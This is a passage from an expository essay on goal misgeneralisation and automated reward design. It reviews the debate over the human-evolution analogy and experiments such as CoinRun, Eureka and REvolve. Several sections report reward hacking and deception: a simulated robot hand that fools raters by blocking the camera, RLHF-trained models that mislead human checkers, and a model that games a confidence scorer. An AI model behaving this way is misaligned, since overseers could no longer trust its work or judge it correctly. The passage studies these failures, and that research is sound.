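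The argument from brevity is also weaker for trained networks than for animals. A genome has to specify a brain with a limited amount of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel, and note that gradient descent has none because it sets the weights directly. A language model, unlike an early human, may also have been trained on a lot of text about what its developers want. If it already represents the intended goal well, adopting that goal may take little extra description. But representing the goal well doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it.

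Developers can also change the training data to separate a proxy from the intended goal. If one maze in ten had a blue door, an agent that wanted red things would fail in those mazes, and training would push it towards a better goal. This works only for differences that developers think of or that happen to occur in training. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model may behave well only because it isn't yet capable enough to find a harmful way to achieve its goal. In that case, a more capable version could behave worse with the same goal.

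In experiments with the simple video game CoinRun, an agent behaved much like the one in the red-door example. Researchers trained it on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. A fixed and correct reward can therefore produce behaviour that fits a proxy. The agent need not have had an internal goal, though, since a habit of running right would look the same. It was also a small network that may not have represented the coin as something to seek, so a more capable model might not make the same mistake.

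The CoinRun agent learned to run right because doing so had always brought it the reward. This proxy was at least as simple as the intended goal, but it was useful throughout training. As with the jewel beetles and the beer bottles, the harm came from a change in the environment.

### The dispute over human evolution

People who expect AI systems to acquire unintended goals often cite humans as an example. Soares argues that natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an individual's genes that spread through its offspring and other relatives. Natural selection gave them hunger and a liking for sex, which served that end. When people became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal. They invented condoms and went on enjoying food. Few people would agree to be killed and replaced by something that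 used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible, an offer Soares asks readers to consider in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

Soares expects the same pattern in AI. He thinks many kinds of training teach similar lessons about how to reason well, because good reasoning works in many situations. But nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers intend. A system could therefore become much more capable in unfamiliar situations even as it stopped behaving well.

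This argument depends only on a gap between what selection favoured and what people came to want. It doesn't depend on selection having favoured easy rewards, because contraception, like artificial sweeteners, made a previously good proxy unreliable.

Pope objects that natural selection and AI training work too differently for the comparison to help. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and its rewards, and each brain then learned its own values from them. People today have learned in the modern environment from birth, rather than learning in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, so we can't use the differences between them to predict how a single trained model will behave in a new situation.

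Pope also says that to repeat what evolution did, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not refer to human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the outer process, and never intervene. He points out that researchers have tried training with inner and outer loops and generally found it inefficient. MAML, for instance, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer one, and later researchers got almost the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

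Pope's distinction between training runs is convincing for learned values, but less so for innate likes. A modern child learns about the modern world from scratch, but inherits its liking for sweetness from ancestors who ate berries. Selection favored the gene for that liking in one environment, and the gene now operates in another. At the level of the genes, this resembles training a model on one kind of data and using it on another. But we can't infer from this resemblance how often trained models will fail in this way, or how badly.

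Some of Pope's critics also dispute his historical claims. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of what passes between generations misleading. Some animals, such as archer fish, learn from others, so death doesn't always erase everything an animal has learned. Pope's main contrast still holds if culture is much richer in humans, but it is then a difference of degree. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence*, Pope says he rejects both the use of humanity's sudden rise as evidence about AI and attempts to keep evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development.

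In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes offers a stronger reply on Soares's behalf, although he doesn't fully agree with either side. He points out that people created much of the new environment themselves. They generated ideas, judged which ones made sense and built on the best, which led to video games, ice cream and hormonal contraception, none of which their ancestors could choose. An AI system that could do the same would keep finding options that its training had never covered. Even if its developers tested it thoroughly in every situation they knew about, it could still create new ones.

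Another objection is that natural selection never had a single target. Kaj Sotala argues in a 2023 essay, one of several that Byrnes's review responds to, that fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and isn't the thing selected for. Selection favoured dark moths over light ones when soot darkened the trees of industrial England, then favoured light moths again when the air became cleaner. The traits that selection favours can therefore change, whereas a developer who trains a model to recognise pictures keeps the same objective. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, but allows that we can restate the argument by treating fitness like the error that training reduces.

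On this view, contraception is a poor example of a broken goal. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. Selection gave them several desires, including a desire to care for children. Most people still want children, and there are more than eight billion of us. If selection favoured caring about offspring, it succeeded, and that care has lasted through enormous changes in how people live.

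Old desires can persist while their results change. With contraception, the same mixture of desires that once produced large families now produces fewer than two children per woman in many countries. We can describe this as a success, because people still love their children, or as a failure, because they have fewer of them. Developers face the same ambiguity if they reward a model for something that usually, but not always, accompanies what they want. The model may keep pursuing what they rewarded, which helps only if they rewarded the right thing.

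Byrnes thinks the dispute often compares AI training with the wrong process. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he proposes comparing it with learning during one person's life. The human genome then corresponds to the code that developers write, including the reward function. A person's learning corresponds to the training run, and the adult corresponds to the trained model. Developers take over the role of evolution, but they design the code deliberately.

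His main reason is practical. Automated search works well for finding something complicated that is quick to test, such as a network that recognises trucks, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles, but testing one can take weeks on a supercomputer, so people design them by hand and leave only a few settings to a search.

If Byrnes is right, the Baldwin effect has no direct role in ordinary training, because training doesn't change the reward function in the code, just as a person's learning doesn't rewrite their genome. The relevant evidence is then how rewards shape what people come to want, and it is mixed. Someone who grows up with a beloved dog usually goes on caring about dogs, which suggests that learned goals can resemble what was rewarding. But most people would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure if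 using it would kill their family, so they don't simply pursue reward. Byrnes doesn't find the comparison reassuring, and says that giving a system the intended goals raises very difficult problems whichever comparison is right.

Training is least like lifetime learning when the trained model is itself a learner. In an update, Byrnes acknowledges that one could call GPT-3 a learning algorithm that an automated search discovered, since its later layers use what its earlier layers have worked out, but he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level intelligence. The more a model learns while it is working, the more its training resembles evolution, in which a long outer process sets the starting point for many short periods of learning. Even then, the reward the developers chose for the outer process stays fixed unless they let a search change it too.

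## What happens when AI developers put the reward itself under search?

Several research groups have let a search change the reward, which adds the outer loop that an ordinary training run lacks. Whether such a search drifts towards rewards that are easy to collect depends mostly on what it measures. Some searches use an independent score, such as whether a team won its match. Others use the learner's rating of its own work, or a rating from a person or another model.

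### Rewards that evolved to win matches

In the video game capture the flag, two teams try to steal each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play it in teams of two. An agent takes 4,500 actions in a five-minute match, and the result doesn't indicate which ones mattered. Agents rewarded only for the result learned nothing. So each agent in the population learned from its own set of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent to send them back to base.

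DeepMind (2019), which built the system, calls the method a two-tier optimisation. In the inner loop, the agents play thousands of matches, and gradient descent adjusts each agent's network to increase the agent's own rewards. In the outer loop, the system periodically compares two agents by their chances of beating each other. The weaker agent copies the stronger one's network and rewards. Each copied reward then has a 5% chance of rising or falling by a fifth, and the agent plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

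The evolved rewards helped. Jaderberg and colleagues trained one population with the game's standard points as rewards and another that differed only in evolving its own rewards. In a simplified game without opponents, agents with the standard rewards collected 14 flags per match, and agents with evolved rewards collected 23. The final agents, which also had a better memory, collected 37. In the full game, a team of two of these final agents captured 16 more flags per match than a team of two people.

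The rewards also changed as the agents improved. Early on, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag both doubled.

But the search could not have produced a completely perverse reward. The researchers decided at the start which events were good and which were bad, and changing a number by a fifth never changes its sign, so no agent could evolve a positive reward for being tagged.

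Simulated football provides a better test of a reward that is easy to collect but unhelpful. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used a similar method to train 32 agents to play two against two. Besides a reward for scoring and a penalty for conceding, the agents had one reward for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal and another for running towards the ball. A player can collect the last reward without touching the ball, and if both teammates chase the ball, they leave the rest of the pitch empty.

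At first, the agents learned to run at the ball as fast as they could. This helped beginners, and agents with the extra rewards started beating a randomly moving opponent much sooner than agents without them. But the reward for running at the ball soon lost weight relative to the others. The players spread out, and long passes became more common. To test passing, Liu and colleagues gave one player the ball with two opponents in front of it and a teammate to one side. After 5 billion steps of training, 100 trials produced no successful passes with the teammate on the left and 31 with the teammate on the right. After 80 billion steps, the numbers were 76 and 56.

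The outer loop could also set how far ahead the agents looked for each reward. They came to look further and further ahead for scoring, but quickly became short-sighted about running at the ball.

So selection on match results reduced the easy reward for running at the ball once it stopped helping. How much this improved play is less certain, because the main comparisons don't include a population in which that reward stayed fixed.

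This isn't a Baldwin process, because the weaker agent copies what the stronger one has learned. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) classifies such methods as Lamarckian for this reason. The difference affects how long an easy reward stays useful. Kanagawa and Doya's newborns inherited no skills, so a reward that helped only beginners could be useful in every generation. The population of football players needed such a reward only once, because later players inherited their predecessors' skills.

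### Rewards written by language models

Adjusting 13 numbers is a small search. A language model can write a reward as a computer program, which can combine anything the simulator measures. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used the language model GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. Their search works like this:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, such as opening a cabinet door, and writes 16 reward programs.
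2. A new agent trains from scratch on each program that runs.
3. A separate task score ranks the trained agents. For the cabinet, the score depends only on whether the door is open far enough.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a summary of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.
5. After five rounds, the search returns the program with the highest task score.

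Ma and colleagues ran the search five times for each of 29 tasks. The resulting rewards beat human experts' rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. Some of them tended to fall when the expert's reward rose, yet agents trained on them performed much better.

The instructions to GPT-4 favour rewards that agents can learn to obtain. If part of a reward hardly changes during training, GPT-4 should assume that the agent can't optimise it, and rescale, rewrite or discard it. This rule applies to rewards that are too hard to obtain, but also to rewards that the agent collects in full from the start, since neither would change much. It would miss a reward that the agent gradually learns to collect without doing the task, because that reward would rise steadily, and only the task score can reveal the problem.

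Of the methods here, this one comes closest to a Baldwin process. Each agent starts from scratch and doesn't pass on its skills, but what it learned helps determine which reward program survives. The resemblance is incomplete because GPT-4 receives a summary of the parent's training, whereas an animal's mutations don't depend on what its parents learned. The search favours rewards that an agent can learn from in the available training time. As long as the task score is sound, it doesn't favour rewards that are easy to collect without doing the task.

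The task score isn't always sound. For a simulated humanoid, it measured only how fast the robot ran. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on the robot's running, the resulting robot was slightly slower but more stable, and a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both versions preferred it. The original reward had produced the speed that the score measured, so its fault came from the score.

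Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, point out a dilemma: anyone who can write a good task score could probably have written a good reward. They used human judgement instead. In each round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of short videos of trained agents, and the system turned their choices into ratings like those of chess players. GPT-4 then altered or combined highly rated rewards. New judges compared the final agents, with these results for driving a simulated car:

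| Driver | Rating |
|---|---|
| Expert human driver | 1586 |
| Agent trained with REvolve's reward | 1575 |
| Agent trained with Eureka's reward, using human feedback | 1499 |
| Agent trained with an expert's reward | 1397 |

On the usual chess scale, these ratings mean that judges would prefer the human driver to REvolve's agent only about 52% of the time, and would prefer REvolve's agent to the one with the expert's reward about 74% of the time. Hazra and colleagues ran each search only twice, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

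Another of their results shows that a written score can be misleading. They used REvolve's best reward to train a new agent in heavier traffic. The agent got 0.68 on the researchers' own driving score, close to the human driver's 0.75, but its runs lasted only 135 steps on average, while the human completed all 1,000. A search that relied on this score would rate a car that soon fails almost as highly as a human driver.

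### Can a language model write the outer score too?

Researchers have since tried to remove more of the human work. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had a small language model write the rewards. From a description of the task, the model also wrote three scoring programs, which voted on the best reward. They ran this system and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, and tested the final rewards with measures they had written themselves. Only Eureka had used these measures in its search.

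On average, both systems' rewards did worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks. The best of the ten often did better than the default, and the new system's best result usually matched or beat Eureka's. Eureka had the researchers' measures and still did badly on average, so the scores that the language model wrote can't be the only problem.

Running a search many times helps only if someone can recognise the best result. If one search in five finds a good reward, ten searches have an 89% chance of finding at least one. But Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten using their own measures, so the new system still needed a human score for this last choice, though not during each search.

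Other recent work has the same difficulty. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a paper on a racing game, notes that a task score can be as hard to design as a reward, because success may be too vague or complex to express as a number. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a finding that when the only feedback is how often the agent succeeds, the search can produce agents that reach the goal but ignore the instruction. For example, if someone asks a robot to carry a cup to the table without tilting it, and the score measures only whether the cup arrives, the search will not reject a reward just because it leads to spills.

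In most earlier systems, a score decided which rewards survived or went into the next prompt, but the model proposing the rewards stayed the same. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) instead trains that model, using how well agents that learned from its rewards perform on validation data kept separate from the training data. This could make the search more efficient, but a flaw in the validation score would then influence every later proposal, not only the choice among existing ones.

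A long search also has more chances to find a reward that exploits a flaw in the score. *R^2E* (2026) divides the work of revising rewards among several roles, including one that explores new ideas and one that keeps training stable, and it keeps a pool of the best rewards so far. It leaves open how to decide when to stop the search.

### Scores that come from the learner itself

For some tasks, developers have no independent score, or getting one takes a lot of effort. A mathematics problem, for example, has a correct answer, but someone has to work it out. Researchers have therefore tried training language models on the models' own answers.

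In *TTRL* (2025), Yuxin Zuo and colleagues had a model answer each problem many times, treated its most common answer as correct, and rewarded every attempt that matched it. One fairly small model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from below 20% to about 40%, although it trained without an answer key.

This can work because a model may often get a problem wrong and still give the right answer more often than any other. But the reward measures agreement, not truth. If $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, its average reward is approximately

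$$\bar{R} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_a\, p(a \mid q)\right]$$

The formula contains nothing about which answer is correct. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Training could change it in two very different ways:

| Model | Average reward | Accuracy |
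|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 44% |
| Always gives what used to be its most common answer | 1 | 60% |
| Answers "7" to every question | 1 | Near 0% |

Both changes earn the same reward, although the first is a real improvement and the second is a disaster. If training starts from a reasonably good model, it will probably produce the improvement first, because the model already tends to give those answers. But nothing in the reward prevents the model from making the second change later.

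Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues observed both stages in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). At first, training on majority answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. With longer training, performance suddenly collapsed as the model learned to give wrong answers that agreed with one another.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues rewarded a model for being confident in its own answers, and it did about as well on mathematics as a model trained on correct answers. But when a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the confidence score, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an easy problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. Its accuracy then collapsed. This didn't happen when the score came from the model as it was at each stage of training.

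Each experiment trains a single model, so no rewards compete and none of this is a Baldwin process. The collapses happen because the reward itself has replaced fitness as the measure of success, the same flaw that would let the worthless reward win in the earlier invented example. Developers can reduce the danger by keeping even a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them begins to fall. They are then selecting with an independent score again.

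### Does retraining a reward model close its loopholes?

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no single correct answer, so developers often collect people's choices between pairs of outputs and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores far more outputs than people could read.

A fixed reward model is only reliable for the kinds of output it was trained on. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on early play, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going endlessly. The remedy was to keep collecting people's opinions of the agent's latest play, so that they could mark down the endless rallies, and to retrain the reward model on those opinions.

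Retraining therefore closes only the loopholes that raters can recognise. In another of the team's experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to fool the raters by placing itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The same thing can happen with text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked people to check, in limited time, a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human approval. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. On questions about long passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points.

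More ratings from the same people may not help. Suppose honest work succeeds 70% of the time and raters approve it only when it succeeds, while faking never succeeds but convinces them 90% of the time. A reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would still give faking the higher score. To change the result, developers would have to give the raters better tools or more time, until faking convinced them less than 70% of the time.

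REvolve avoids an outdated reward model by having people judge newly trained agents in every round. But the videos they watch last only 30 to 40 seconds, so the search does not select against a fault that usually appears after a minute.

Retraining could also favour rewards that the current model already satisfies, in two ways. First, people can compare only the outputs they see. If every output has the same fault, their comparisons won't train the new reward model to penalise it. Developers can counter this by including outputs from other models or from people. Second, developers might keep whichever reward model gives their current model the highest score, which selects for easy approval. They can avoid this by keeping the one that best predicts new human judgements.

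A search can have a milder version of this bias. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a reward-design system for a racing agent. The system trains agents only on the candidate rewards that best fit earlier preferences, which saves computing time but means that it may never try an unusual reward. It also uses one model to describe clips of the trained agents and another to pick the better agent, so what each model tends to miss affects the outcome. A person gives feedback on the winner but doesn't see the candidates the system rejected.

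These failures also come from a flawed outer measure. They would occur even if the learner learned instantly, because they depend on what the raters approve or the reward model scores highly.

### Judging a reward too early

Even an accurate score can select the wrong reward if developers use it too soon. Training an agent is expensive, so they may want to test each reward with a short run. Suppose that an agent's performance after $t$ steps is

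$$P(t) = v\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $v$ is the best performance the reward can lead to and $\tau$ sets how long learning takes. Take a quick reward with $v = 0.8$ and $\tau = 100$, and a slow one with $v = 1$ and $\tau = 600$.

| Steps of training | Performance with the quick reward | Performance with the slow reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

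A developer who plans to train the final agent for 3,000 steps but tests the rewards for only 200 steps will wrongly pick the quick reward.

Yuhuai Wu and colleagues named this problem short-horizon bias in 2018. They studied searches that adjust the learning rate, which sets how large a step gradient descent takes. Training in this setting is like rolling a ball along the gently sloping floor of a steep valley while random pushes knock it against the sides. Smaller steps quickly reduce the bouncing, which looks like progress, but they also slow the ball's movement along the floor. A search that measures results after only a few steps therefore makes the learning rate too small. Wu and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model and found the same bias when they trained neural networks.

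Short-horizon bias resembles the Baldwin effect's pull towards quick rewards, and the arithmetic is almost the same. But when an animal's life is short, the quick reward is the fitter one. A short test stands in for a longer training run, so favouring the quick reward there is a measurement error, unless the developer also intends to stop the final run after 200 steps.

The capture-the-flag method has a version of this bias because it compares agents by their current performance. Jaderberg and colleagues list this "greedy" search as a limitation. Bai and colleagues warn that such methods can lose "late bloomers" and describe a later version that divides the population into groups, which preserves more variety, and also considers how fast each agent is improving. In the example above, the agent with the slow reward is behind after 400 steps, at 0.49 against 0.79, but its performance is rising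 almost six times as fast.

Researchers who search for better learning rules have tried other solutions. In 2021 Paul Vicol and colleagues introduced a method that still adjusts the rule after short stretches of training, but keeps a record of earlier adjustments so it can credit them with later effects. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, by Sebastian Flennerhag and colleagues, lets the learner train for extra steps, then adjusts the rule so that the learner would have reached the same point sooner. This extends the search further ahead with little extra computation, although it still doesn't cover the whole run.

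The simplest solution is to train every candidate fully. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, did this for learning rules written by language models. They trained each rule five times on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four powerful processors, so a ten-generation search took more than 12 days. Full runs remove the bias that comes from stopping early, but Sygkounas and colleagues scored each run by its best performance at any point. A rule that does well briefly and then fails can therefore score as highly as one that keeps working.
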